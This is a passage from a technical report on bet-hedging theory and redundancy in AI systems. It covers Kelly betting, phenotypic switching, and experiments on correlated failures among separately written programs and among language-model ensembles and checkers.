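Suppose each generation is equally likely to face a wet or a dry environment. Wet specialists multiply by 3 in the wet and by 0 in the dry, and dry specialists do the reverse. A population of only wet specialists grows by an average factor of 1.5 per generation, but its chance of surviving ten generations is 1 in 1,024. If it survives, it is 59,049 times its original size. Its average size after ten generations, about 58 times the original, comes entirely from this rare outcome.

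An even mix of the two types loses half its members every generation and triples the other half, so the population always grows by a factor of 1.5. It also reaches about 58 times its original size after ten generations, but it does so every time. Its growth rate is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits per generation.

The mix works only if newborns in every generation take either type at random. If offspring copied their parents, one wet generation would leave only wet specialists, and the next dry one would kill them. Mixing also helps only because everyone faces the same environment at once. If each individual faced wet or dry conditions independently, half of a large uniform population would succeed in every generation, and the population would grow by a factor of 1.5 without any mixing. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025)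 similarly argues that a population survives much better if its members disperse to places with different histories.

A gambler who reinvests winnings faces the same arithmetic. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) considers a gambler who receives tips over a noisy wire and bets on them at even money. Betting everything on each tip gives the highest expected capital, but the gambler eventually goes broke with probability one. Kelly's rule is to maximise the expected logarithm of capital at every bet. When the gambler stakes everything across the possible outcomes, this means dividing the money in proportion to their probabilities. A gambler who does this will almost surely get ahead of anyone who uses a different fixed split, and stay ahead. The size of the payouts doesn't affect the split. If the wet environment occurred 80 percent of the time, 80 percent of the population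 should be wet specialists, whether they multiply by 3 or by 30.

The split depends on the forecast. If a designer expected wet conditions 90 percent of the time and divided the population 90 to 10, but conditions were wet only half the time, the population would shrink by about 10 percent per generation.

### When mixing is not worth it

A generalist, the biological counterpart of a compromise policy, beats the even mix in the example only if it multiplies by more than 1.5 in both environments. A generalist that multiplies by 1.6 grows at 0.678 bits, and one that multiplies by 1.4 grows at 0.485 bits.

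Mixing also helps less when the wrong environment does less harm. If a misplaced specialist multiplies by 1 instead of 0, mixing increases growth only when each environment occurs more than a quarter of the time. At 80 percent wet, a uniform population of wet specialists grows at 1.27 bits and an 80–20 mix at 1.20. Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, note that the rule of matching the split to the probabilities doesn't directly apply when the wrong environment isn't lethal.

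Mixing two types gives a population little protection if both do well and badly at the same times. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in temporally fluctuating environments* (Browning and Hamis, 2025) models types whose growth rates fluctuate at random. A type with average growth μ and standard deviation σ has a long-term rate of μ − σ²/2, so volatility slows its growth. If two types have the same μ and a σ of 1, volatility lowers the long-term rate by 0.5 for either type alone and by (1 + ρ)/4 for an even mix, where ρ is the correlation between them. Mixing therefore halves the reduction when the types are uncorrelated, but removes only a tenth of it when the correlation is 0.8. A type that does worse on its own can still be worth including. In one of the paper's examples, a fast-growing type and a nearly dormant one have negatively correlated growth rates, and a population that is about 32 percent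 dormant grows 12 percent faster than the fast type alone.

### What a cue is worth

A cue is any observation that helps predict the environment. If a perfect cue arrives before each generation, everyone can take the right type and the population triples every time. Its growth rate rises from 0.585 to 1.585 bits. The gain of exactly 1 bit equals the entropy of the environment, a measure of how unpredictable it is, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

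Kelly's formula gives the value of an imperfect cue. If it is right with probability *q* and wrong with probability *p* = 1 − *q*, and the two environments are equally likely, it adds

1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q

bits. At 90 percent accuracy this is 0.531. To obtain it, the population must still hedge, with 90 percent of individuals following the cue and 10 percent doing the opposite. If everyone followed it, the first wrong cue would kill them all, and there is a 65 percent chance of at least one in ten generations.

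| Population | Factor in each generation | Average factor | Long-term growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3 or 0, equally often | 1.5 | dies out |
| Even mix | always 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.585 bits |
| 90 percent accurate cue, split 90–10 | 2.7 when the cue is right, 0.3 when wrong | 2.46 | 1.116 bits |
| Perfect cue | always 3 | 3 | 1.585 bits |

Sensors use up an organism's resources, such as energy and material. Suppose carrying the sensor multiplies every factor in the table by some number below 1. The 90 percent cue is worth having only if that number is above about 0.69, because 2 to the power −0.531 is about 0.69. A perfect cue would be worth having if the number were above 0.5.

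These figures assume that everyone receives the same cue, so all the errors coincide. If individuals instead follow their own equally accurate sensors, and the errors are independent, 90 percent of a large population is right in every generation. This raises the growth factor from 1.5 to 2.7, a gain of 0.848 bits. Each reading carries only 0.531 bits, yet the population gets 80 percent of the way to the factor of 3 that perfect sensors would give, so further information adds less. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) found the same diminishing returns in a model of populations with two types.

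Individuals can also pool their readings. *Cooperation and antagonism in information exchange in a growth scenario* (Burgos and Polani, 2015) models bacteria that each read one feature of their surroundings with 85 percent accuracy and share the results. If fifteen such readings had independent errors, a majority vote would be wrong only about 6 times in 10,000, but each time it was wrong, everyone who followed it would be wrong together. A very large population could guard against this by having 6 in every 10,000 members ignore the vote. A group of fifteen is too small to set aside such a small fraction of its members.

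Memory can serve as a cue without any sensor. Law and Xue simulated seeds in a climate where bad spells lasted about five years, and let the chance of sprouting depend on a seed's age. A seed that has waited several years has probably outlasted the bad spell, so populations whose sprouting depended on age grew faster than those with a fixed sprouting fraction. Growth rose with the number of years a seed could distinguish and levelled off once this exceeded the usual length of a bad spell. Age did not help when each year's conditions were independent of the last.

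### How the speed of change alters the answer

Kussell and Leibler published an influential comparison of sensing and random switching in 2005. In their model, individuals either detect the current environment and switch to the best type for it, or switch at random. The sensing population constantly uses resources to maintain its sensors. The randomly switching population always has a few members of the wrong type, and after each environmental change, the newly favoured minority needs time to take over.

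Kussell and Leibler found that random switching should copy the statistics of the environment. If wet spells last 100 days on average, about 1 percent of wet specialists should switch each day. They also derived the highest cost *c*, as a reduction in growth rate, at which sensing still pays. When all environments last equally long on average and the penalty for being the wrong type is the same everywhere, sensing pays if

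c < (1/τ) · [1 + ln(Δτ/2) − ln(1 + Δ/H) + I]

Here τ is how long an environment lasts on average, Δ is the growth advantage of the right type over the wrong one, *H* is how quickly sensing individuals switch, and *I* is the entropy of the next environment, in natural-logarithm units.

With two alternating environments, *I* is zero because the next one is always the other. If Δ and *H* are both 1 per hour, sensing is worth up to 0.19 per hour when environments last 10 hours, but only 0.0065 when they last 1,000. When changes are rarer, the minority should be smaller and takes longer to grow back. But it grows exponentially, so the delay rises only with the logarithm of τ, whereas the growth lost to carrying a sensor rises in direct proportion to τ. Sensing is worth more when the next environment is harder to predict. If any of ten environments could come next with equal probability, the most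 it can be worth at 10 hours rises from 0.19 to 0.42.

The formula assumes that each environment lasts long enough for the right type to take over. *Phenotypic switching of populations of cells in a stochastic environment* (Hufton, Lin and Galla, 2017) found that mixed populations have the advantage when the environment switches slowly, and uniform ones when it switches quickly. Under rapid change, each individual experiences something close to the average of the two environments, so the type that does best on average wins. A mix was also the best response more often when the environment changed at random than when it changed on a fixed schedule.

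"Quickly" here means relative to how fast the wrong environment does damage. In the wet-and-dry example, the environment may change every generation, but mixing is still essential because a single generation in the wrong environment is fatal. Yang, Kocher and Dill (2025), in *Nonequilibrium Theory for Adaptive Systems in Varying Environments*, show both cases with the same rates of environmental change. When the right type grew at a rate of 1,000 and the wrong one shrank at the same rate, the best switching rates matched the environment's, as Kussell and Leibler had found. When the rates were only 1 and −1, the best population contained only the type suited to the more common environment.

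### Generalism and tracking

Yang and colleagues split long-term growth into two parts. The generalism term is the growth that a population would have if its mix of types bore no relation to the current environment. The tracking term is the extra growth from having more of the right type at the right time. For two environments and two types, it is

tracking = P(wet) · P(dry) · (w₁ − w₂) · Δ

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the average shares of wet specialists during wet and dry periods, and Δ now adds together the advantage of the right type in each environment.

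The product P(wet) · P(dry) is largest when both environments are equally common and approaches zero as one becomes nearly permanent. If it is wet 99 percent of the time, a wet specialist that never changes matches its environment 99 percent of the time, so even perfect tracking could improve on it by only one percentage point.

The difference *w*₁ − *w*₂ depends on how fast the environment changes. Suppose an individual gains 1 per day when its type is right and 0 when it is wrong, the environment flips once a day on average, and the individual switches to the right type at a rate of 10 per day and to the wrong one at 0.2 per day. It is then right about 90 percent of the time and gains about 0.9 per day, 0.5 from generalism and 0.4 from tracking. If the environment flips 100 times a day, the individual is right about 52 percent of the time and the tracking term falls to about 0.02.

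An individual can react to its environment without gaining anything from it. Yang and colleagues give the example of an individual that switches 100 times faster in one environment than in the other, but equally fast in both directions within each. It is right only half the time, the same as an individual that ignores its environment.

Kussell and Leibler found that sensors are a poor choice when the environment changes slowly, but Yang and colleagues found that slow change makes tracking the environment more valuable. The two results are compatible because a mixed population can track the environment without sensors. During a wet period, the wet specialists outbreed the others, so the population's makeup shifts even though no individual has detected the change. The slower the change, the more of the possible gain this process captures.

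### How far the analogy reaches to AI agents

Nearly all of this theory is about living things. Cohen writes about plants, as do Law and Xue. Hufton and colleagues, like Browning and Hamis, write about cells and their response to drugs. Kelly suggests that the betting model may apply to other economic situations if profits can be reinvested and stakes divided. Burgos and Polani use bacteria to illustrate a more general model of growth. Yang and colleagues mention "engineered systems" only in their last sentence, where they suggest that the theory can help decide when to invest in static robustness and when to invest in responsiveness. Applying these results to AI agents is therefore an extrapolation.

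It works best for a fleet that pays for its own replacement. Suppose the survey robots described earlier earn the money for the next season's robots, so each season's score sets the factor by which the fleet multiplies. With an 80 percent chance of firm ground, the firm-ground specialist has the highest average score, 8 against the adaptive robot's 7.6. But a fleet of only firm-ground specialists disappears in its first sandy season. The adaptive robot's compounded average is 7.55, and no mix of the four designs does better. The best mix of the two specialists, with three-quarters built for firm ground, averages 6.06 when compounded.

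If the same company had a fixed budget for new robots every season, its results would add up instead of compounding, and it should build the firm-ground specialist. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. Many AI deployments are probably closer to this case, since a failed software agent usually loses its operator some money or time and leaves the other copies intact.

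Fleets also lack natural selection unless someone supplies it. A bacterial colony with 1 percent of the right type can recover because that 1 percent multiplies. A robot fleet with 1 percent sand specialists still has 1 percent after a month on sand, unless the operator notices which robots are succeeding and builds more of them. Software is easier to copy, so an operator could quickly shift work towards the agents that are succeeding. But this requires a reliable measure of success, which means the operator is doing the sensing for the fleet.

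The advantage predicted by the theory also holds only in the long run. In an example by Tal and Tran, a population with the best long-term growth rate and a more cautious rival could still overtake each other after about 500 generations. They note that many gamblers bet less than they would under Kelly's rule, because the rule can produce enormous temporary losses and because people who estimate probabilities from past data often bet too much. A small population may not survive large temporary losses. *Pareto-optimal trade-off for phenotypic switching of populations in a stochastic environment* (2022) links greater variance in growth to a higher risk of extinction and treats the choice as a trade-off between growth and risk. But in simulations by Okabe and colleagues of shrinking populations with the same long-term growth rate, those with more variable growth were more likely to be alive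 after 100 generations, because only a run of luck could save them. In another of their examples, the best way to divide a population between a risky habitat and a safe one depended on the number of generations considered.

Bet-hedging offers almost nothing to a single agent with one attempt, such as a Mars lander. One agent cannot be divided between a wet specialist and a dry specialist, and choosing its type by coin toss gives it a one-half chance of failure. The designer needs a generalist, a sensor or a better forecast, and has to use the single-agent rules to compare them.

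The analogy is weakest where every lost unit matters. The even mix survives but loses half its members in every generation, which is tolerable for seeds but not for aircraft or driverless cars carrying people. Operators have to make each of these machines safe in every environment it is likely to meet, even if a mixed fleet would grow faster.

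## Experiments on redundancy: do different programs and models fail together?

When the failure of even one machine would matter, designers build redundancy into each machine instead of spreading it across a fleet. A common design runs three versions of a program on every input and acts on the answer that at least two of them give. The vote fails only when two or more versions fail on the same input, so its value depends on how often that happens.

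Suppose three versions decide by majority vote and each fails on 1 percent of inputs. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. Now suppose that 0.2 points of each version's 1 percent come from inputs on which all three fail, and that the remaining failures are independent. The vote fails on all of those shared inputs and occasionally on others, for a total of about 0.22 percent. This is still lower than a single version's failure rate, but about seven times the rate if all failures were independent.

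| Number of versions | Vote fails if failures are independent | Vote fails if 0.2 points are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.22% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.20% |

Adding versions soon stops helping, because no number of them can take the failure rate below the shared 0.2 percent.

Identical copies of a program share every design fault, which is why the backup guidance computer on the Ariane 5 rocket failed along with the main one in 1996. In N-version programming, an approach from the 1970s, separate teams write programs from the same specification to try to avoid this. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* traces the idea to hardware, where physical wear causes independent failures, and notes that it does not automatically bring the same benefit for design faults in software.

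### Why separately written programs share failures

Eckhardt and Lee gave the main theoretical reason in 1985: some inputs are hard for everyone. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, use this theory to study programs written by people and by language models. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. The probability that two versions fail together is then the average of θ(*x*)² over all inputs, which equals

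(average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so programs written by two teams that never communicate will still usually fail together more often than independent programs would.

Suppose 2 percent of inputs are hard, half of all versions fail on each of them, and no version fails on anything else. Each version then fails on 1 percent of inputs, but two versions fail together on 0.5 percent, fifty times the rate under independence. A majority vote among three versions fails on half of the hard inputs, or 1 percent overall, so it is no better than a single version. If only 1.25 percent of inputs were hard, but 80 percent of versions failed on each of them, the vote would fail on 1.12 percent of inputs, slightly more than a single version. Voting helps on inputs that fewer than half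 of the versions get wrong and hurts on inputs that more than half get wrong.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to versions that come from different development processes, such as teams using different languages or algorithms. Their formula replaces the variance in difficulty with the covariance between the two processes' difficulties. Covariance can be negative, so if the inputs that are hard for one process are easy for the other, a pair of versions can fail together less often than if they failed independently.

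Almeida and colleagues collected old human solutions to three programming problems from an online judging site and generated new solutions with 14 language models. They then paired the programs, counting a pair as failing only if both programs failed. On one problem, at an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000, pairing would make failure 10,000 times rarer if programs failed independently. Pairing two human programs made it 168 times rarer, pairing two model-written programs about 3,300 times, and pairing one of each about 6,300 times. Some of these mixed pools did better than independence would predict. On about three-quarters of the test inputs, some 43 percent of the human programs failed, compared with only about 2.5 percent of the programs from commercial models.

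But on another problem, the models' programs failed often on nearly every input while most human programs passed, probably because the models got details such as the output format wrong. Almeida and colleagues also warn against overinterpreting the largest improvements. Pools with such low average failure rates consist mostly of perfect programs, so a single remaining fault can dominate the result.

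Their pairs need only one correct program, an advantage that many agents lack. This suits an alarm that should sound if either program detects danger. But when two programs propose different actions, an agent still needs a way to choose between them.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment and its repetition

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a simple antimissile program, which decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially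 more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson concluded that designers must use N-version programming with care and include dependent errors when calculating its reliability.

Advocates of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing the experiment. However, Almeida and colleagues cite a later study by Cai and others in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner development process greatly reduced the number of coincident failures.

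In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs. They kept the original specification, the 200 entrance tests and the million random inputs. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, 48 of which produced a program that passed the entrance tests.

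At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The excess was greater among programs in the same language. At least two of the 13 Pascal programs failed on 419 inputs, compared with fewer than 3 expected. Programs from different agent systems also often failed on the same inputs. Of the 158 pairs from different systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

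One mistake caused most of this. Two conditions in the specification ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can cover them when they form a long, flat triangle, so these programs rejected some sets of points that fit. The 200 entrance tests were too few to catch the fault, since a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92 percent chance of passing them all.

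Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible trios of programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. About 68 percent of the trios never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs.

The published counts indicate where the improvement came from. They are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs. A trio fails on those inputs if it contains at least two of the 18, which is true of 5,406 trios, or about 31 percent. That averages 131 failures per trio across all trios, almost exactly the mean that Ron and colleagues report. The same 419 inputs account for about 157 of the average single program's 387 failures, so voting reduced the effect of the shared fault by only a sixth. Most of the other 230 came from one bad program that failed 10,469 times, and voting removed nearly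 all of them.

Voting can therefore help even when versions do not fail independently. A vote removes the failures that only one version has, and these may be a large part of the total even when versions fail together far more often than chance would predict. It does little about a fault that many versions share. It can also do worse than a single version, since a trio of one perfect program and two that share the circle fault fails on 419 inputs.

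Ron and colleagues consider their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful strategy. But they tested only one specification, and much of the benefit came from a single program that a longer entrance test would probably have rejected. A program with that failure rate has only about a 12 percent chance of passing 200 tests, and a much smaller chance of passing 1,000.

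### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested many more specifications, giving 224 programming-contest problems to twelve language models in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and counted each remaining program as reliable on a problem only if it passed every further test. The average reliability of a single program was 0.88. Voting among three programs raised it to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91.

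Nogueira and colleagues calculated how reliable each group would have been if its members' failures were independent. Groups of three achieved 43% of the improvement that independence would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. By that measure, independent failures would have raised the five-program vote's reliability to about 0.95.

The choice of model mattered most. Groups of programs from one model achieved 0.27 of the possible gain with three members and 0.24 with five, while groups from different models achieved 0.44. Using different programming languages raised the share from 0.37 to 0.44, and changing the prompt style hardly affected it. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

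Even so, no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. Programs from GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98, while votes from the strongest pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. A designer who can identify the best model may therefore do better by using only that one. The twelve models did not include the largest frontier systems, but a stronger model would raise both the quality of the voting programs and the single-model reliability that a vote has to beat.

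Programs can also look more diverse than they are. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. Most of the 34 programs that failed on one problem had the same fault, even though they failed in 16 different patterns. The task depended on where values lay in a grid, but these programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size. This shortcut failed on different inputs depending on the details of each program.

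### Wrong answers that language models share

When an agent decides what to do by a vote among several language models, the most dangerous failure is for the models to give the same wrong answer, because their agreement makes it look reliable. If they gave different wrong answers, the agent could at least detect the disagreement.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give one-third. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, models agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline because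 some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common could agree on them, just as Eckhardt and Lee's programmers fail on the same hard inputs.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but models from different companies could also make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on more than 99.8 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even after controlling for company and architecture.

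Nogueira and colleagues found that failures were less correlated among stronger models, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' result, but the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues compared which wrong option two models chose, while Nogueira and colleagues compared which tests two programs failed, regardless of what the programs output. Two models might rarely fail on the same question and still give the same wrong answer when they do.

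Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Good judges should agree about weak applicants, so some of these rejections may be deserved, but the 20 firms gave those applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

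The same problem affects a model that checks another model's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models check the same claims and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, 1 percent of false claims would get past both, but with a correlation of 0.36 the share is 4.2 percent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the share to 3.3 percent, while leaving it at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 7 percent lowers the share to 2.8 percent. Modestly better models can therefore stop more false claims than noticeably more diverse ones.

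Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 open models. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

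An operator usually has no answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues show how to detect some shared errors without one. The operator asks two models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether one number is smaller than another and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses shared errors where both models accept only the false claim, and these are most of the shared errors made by models that rarely contradict themselves.

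### The ceiling set by questions that every model gets wrong

A system that chooses among its models' answers can't be right when all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this to show that if all the models are wrong at once on a fraction β of questions, no method that picks one of their answers can have an accuracy above 1 − β. The limit applies to majority votes, to routers that send each question to one model, and to cascades that try a cheap model before an expensive one.

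Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions, so β, the share of questions that every model failed, was about 5.2 percent. A perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever any model gives one, would therefore have scored 94.8 percent. The best single model scored 83.6 percent, so the selector could have gained 11.2 points. A designer can estimate this possible gain from one set of graded questions before building an ensemble, and can drop the idea if the gain would not justify the cost.

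Researchers more often report the average correlation between pairs of models, but this cannot reveal β. Here are two groups of three models, each answering four questions:

| Question | Models that are wrong in group A | Models that are wrong in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one. Every statistic about single models or pairs is therefore the same in both groups, including the pairwise correlation, which is zero. But the three models in group A never all fail together, so the ceiling is 100 percent, while in group B it is 75 percent. A majority vote gets only one question right in group A and three in group B. The ceiling is a poor guide to how well a vote will do because a vote needs most of the models to be right, while a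 perfect selector needs only one.

Estimating joint failures from pairs of models becomes less accurate as the number of models grows. Suppose every model fails on the same 5 percent of questions, and each independently fails on 20 percent of the rest. Two models fail together on 8.8 percent of questions and five models on 5.03 percent, but adding more models never brings the rate below 5 percent. Chen compared the mathematics results with a standard statistical model that uses only pairwise correlations. Its predictions were accurate for pairs, but for all 67 models it predicted a joint failure rate of 2.1 percent, less than half the observed 5.2 percent. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only 17 joint failures, but Chen found the same kind of underestimate on programming problems.

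Multiple-choice questions can hide joint failures. Of 79 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the options, every model failed on the same 10. Average accuracy also fell, from 66 to 51 percent. Guessing probably explains part of the difference, because with four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer by luck. An agent that has to write a program or plan a repair gets no list of options, so multiple-choice tests may make its ensemble look safer than it is.

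### Ordinary votes and deliberately diverse ensembles

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of them, but achieving that score requires some way to tell which model is right. A majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

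Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the 15 models scored about 0.75 on average, and the vote beat 11 of them, so it would have been a reasonable hedge for someone who had to choose a model without any test results. The vote lost to the best model partly because an ordinary vote gives the weakest models the same weight as the strongest. Chen found the same problem across 455 trios of models. On average, a trio's vote scored 10 points below its best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones.

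Sending each question to the most suitable model is also difficult. A router that Chen trained on a mixed set of questions scored 0.906, compared with 0.901 for the best single model. Another router, which used a language model to read each question and a description of every model's strengths, sent all the questions to the same model.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) kept the majority vote and chose its members for their differences. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' responses became when compressed together. Responses with similar patterns compress well together. They then shuffled the characters in each response and repeated the measurement to remove the similarity that came from length and character frequency. What remained reflected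 how the models ordered and structured their text.

Tieman and Markou used this measure to select the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible groups of five models and tested them on ten unrelated benchmarks. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 correct for groups of equally capable models. On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority.

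This result is compatible with the Colombian one because Manrique and colleagues compared a vote with the best available model, whereas Tieman and Markou compared a diverse vote with an ordinary vote among models of similar ability. Their result shows that a designer who has decided to use a vote can remove about a tenth of its wrong answers by choosing members carefully, without an answer key for the task. It does not show that five diverse models beat the best one.

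On some of the questions where a group avoided a wrong answer, it reached no majority instead of the right answer. This helps only if the agent can do something safe when it gets no answer. A survey robot can stop and wait for instructions, but an aircraft in flight can't. Under a stricter rule that required four of the five models to agree, the diverse groups declined more questions, and the answers they gave were no more likely to be right.

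Chen also found a small benefit from combining different models of similar accuracy. Votes among three such models beat votes among three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. On a set of questions where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

### Changing the amount of redundancy at run time

A fixed vote runs the same number of agents on easy and hard tasks. *HACO* (Li and Du, 2026) describes a system that decides how many agents to run for each task. It is meant for workflows in which agents have roles such as planner or debugger. Each role has several candidates, and each candidate combines a language model with the place where it runs, such as a data centre in a particular region. The place matters because a capable model is no use if its network connection fails.

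HACO keeps a running estimate of each candidate's output quality, its chance of completing a task and its delay. It ranks the candidates optimistically, with a bonus for those it has tried only a few times, so that a promising newcomer gets a chance. It then adds candidates in that order until it expects at least one to succeed. For this step it uses pessimistic estimates, so that it doesn't stop too soon. If *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are the pessimistic chances of success, it stops when

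1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)(1 − R₃)… ≥ τ

where τ is the reliability that the operator wants. With a target of 0.95 and candidates that each have a 70 percent chance of success, two candidates give 0.91 and three give 0.973, so HACO runs three. If conditions worsened and each candidate's chance fell to 40 percent, it would run six. The candidates work in parallel, and HACO returns the result of the highest-ranked one that finishes successfully. It also records how every candidate did, which improves its estimates for the next task. The spare agents therefore serve as sensors too, which makes HACO a combination of redundancy and adaptivity.

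Li and Du tested HACO on data-analysis tasks with simulated network conditions, which they degraded partway through. A simpler system that always used the candidate with the best record kept returning to candidates that had degraded. The share of its steps in which nothing succeeded rose by 73 percentage points when the network worsened and by 67 when the candidates themselves worsened. HACO switched to other candidates and stayed almost as reliable as a system that ran every candidate every time. On one benchmark, raising τ from 0.70 to 0.95 reduced failed steps from 1.87 to 0.17 percent but required more computation.

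The stopping rule multiplies the candidates' chances of failure, which is correct only if their failures are independent. Suppose three candidates each fail 30 percent of the time, and 10 of those 30 percentage points come from an outage that stops all of them. HACO's formula gives the group a 97.3 percent chance of success, but the true figure is about 89 percent, and adding more candidates could not raise it above 90 percent. The operator could reduce this risk by requiring the candidates to run in different regions, although a fault in a shared model would still affect them all.

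HACO also does not take a vote, so if the highest-ranked candidate completes the task with a wrong answer, HACO returns that answer even if every other candidate disagrees. The degradation tests therefore show that HACO copes well with breakdowns, but they provide little evidence about shared mistakes in reasoning. The experiment by Ron and colleagues covers programming mistakes but not network outages or broken tools.

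### What the test inputs leave out

Most of these experiments draw their inputs from a fixed and familiar source, such as random numbers in set ranges, contest problems or exam questions. Their failure rates apply to that source and may be quite different elsewhere. In the antimissile experiment, the circle fault affected 419 inputs in a million because random points seldom formed the triangles that trigger it. If a deployment produced such triangles one time in ten, 18 of the 48 programs would fail on a tenth of their inputs, and so would 31 percent of the voting trios.

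Testing also can't establish independence when failures are very rare. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion inputs, but even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, a million tests would probably show no joint failures. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that need extremely high reliability. They also find the other arguments for assuming independence too weak.

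Some evidence suggests that failures overlap more in unusual conditions. Nogueira and colleagues tested ordinary inputs separately from edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows. On ordinary inputs, 66 percent of program pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, compared with 72 percent on edge cases. A designer who estimated the overlap from ordinary inputs would therefore overestimate the protection that redundancy gives on edge cases. The edge cases were still within the limits given in the problem statements, so they were closer to unknown values than to unforeseen conditions.

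A few of the Colombian questions are closer to a changed environment. One depended on a 2024 court ruling that Manrique and colleagues say was too recent for the models' training data, and only one of the 15 models answered it correctly. Two others referred to a document that the models did not have, and at most one model got each right. One model with access to the ruling or the document could have done better than all 15, whereas adding more models of the same kind would not have helped much, because they would have lacked the same information.

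These studies also mostly score single answers, whereas an agent acts many times. Tieman and Markou suggest that biases the models share could compound when one agent's output becomes another's input, but they leave this for future work.

Separately written programs also share a specification. If the specification omits a condition, none of the teams has a reason to prepare for it, and tests based on the same specification won't reveal the omission. For example, a second team working from the requirements for InSight's mole could have built a completely different mole that failed in the same crust.

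## Simulation experiments: training agents on varied environments

Teams that write programs separately get variety from having several authors. A designer with only one agent can instead train it in many environments before deploying it. Most of this training takes place in simulation, where new environments are easy to create and a robot can fall without being damaged.

### Domain randomisation and its automatic form

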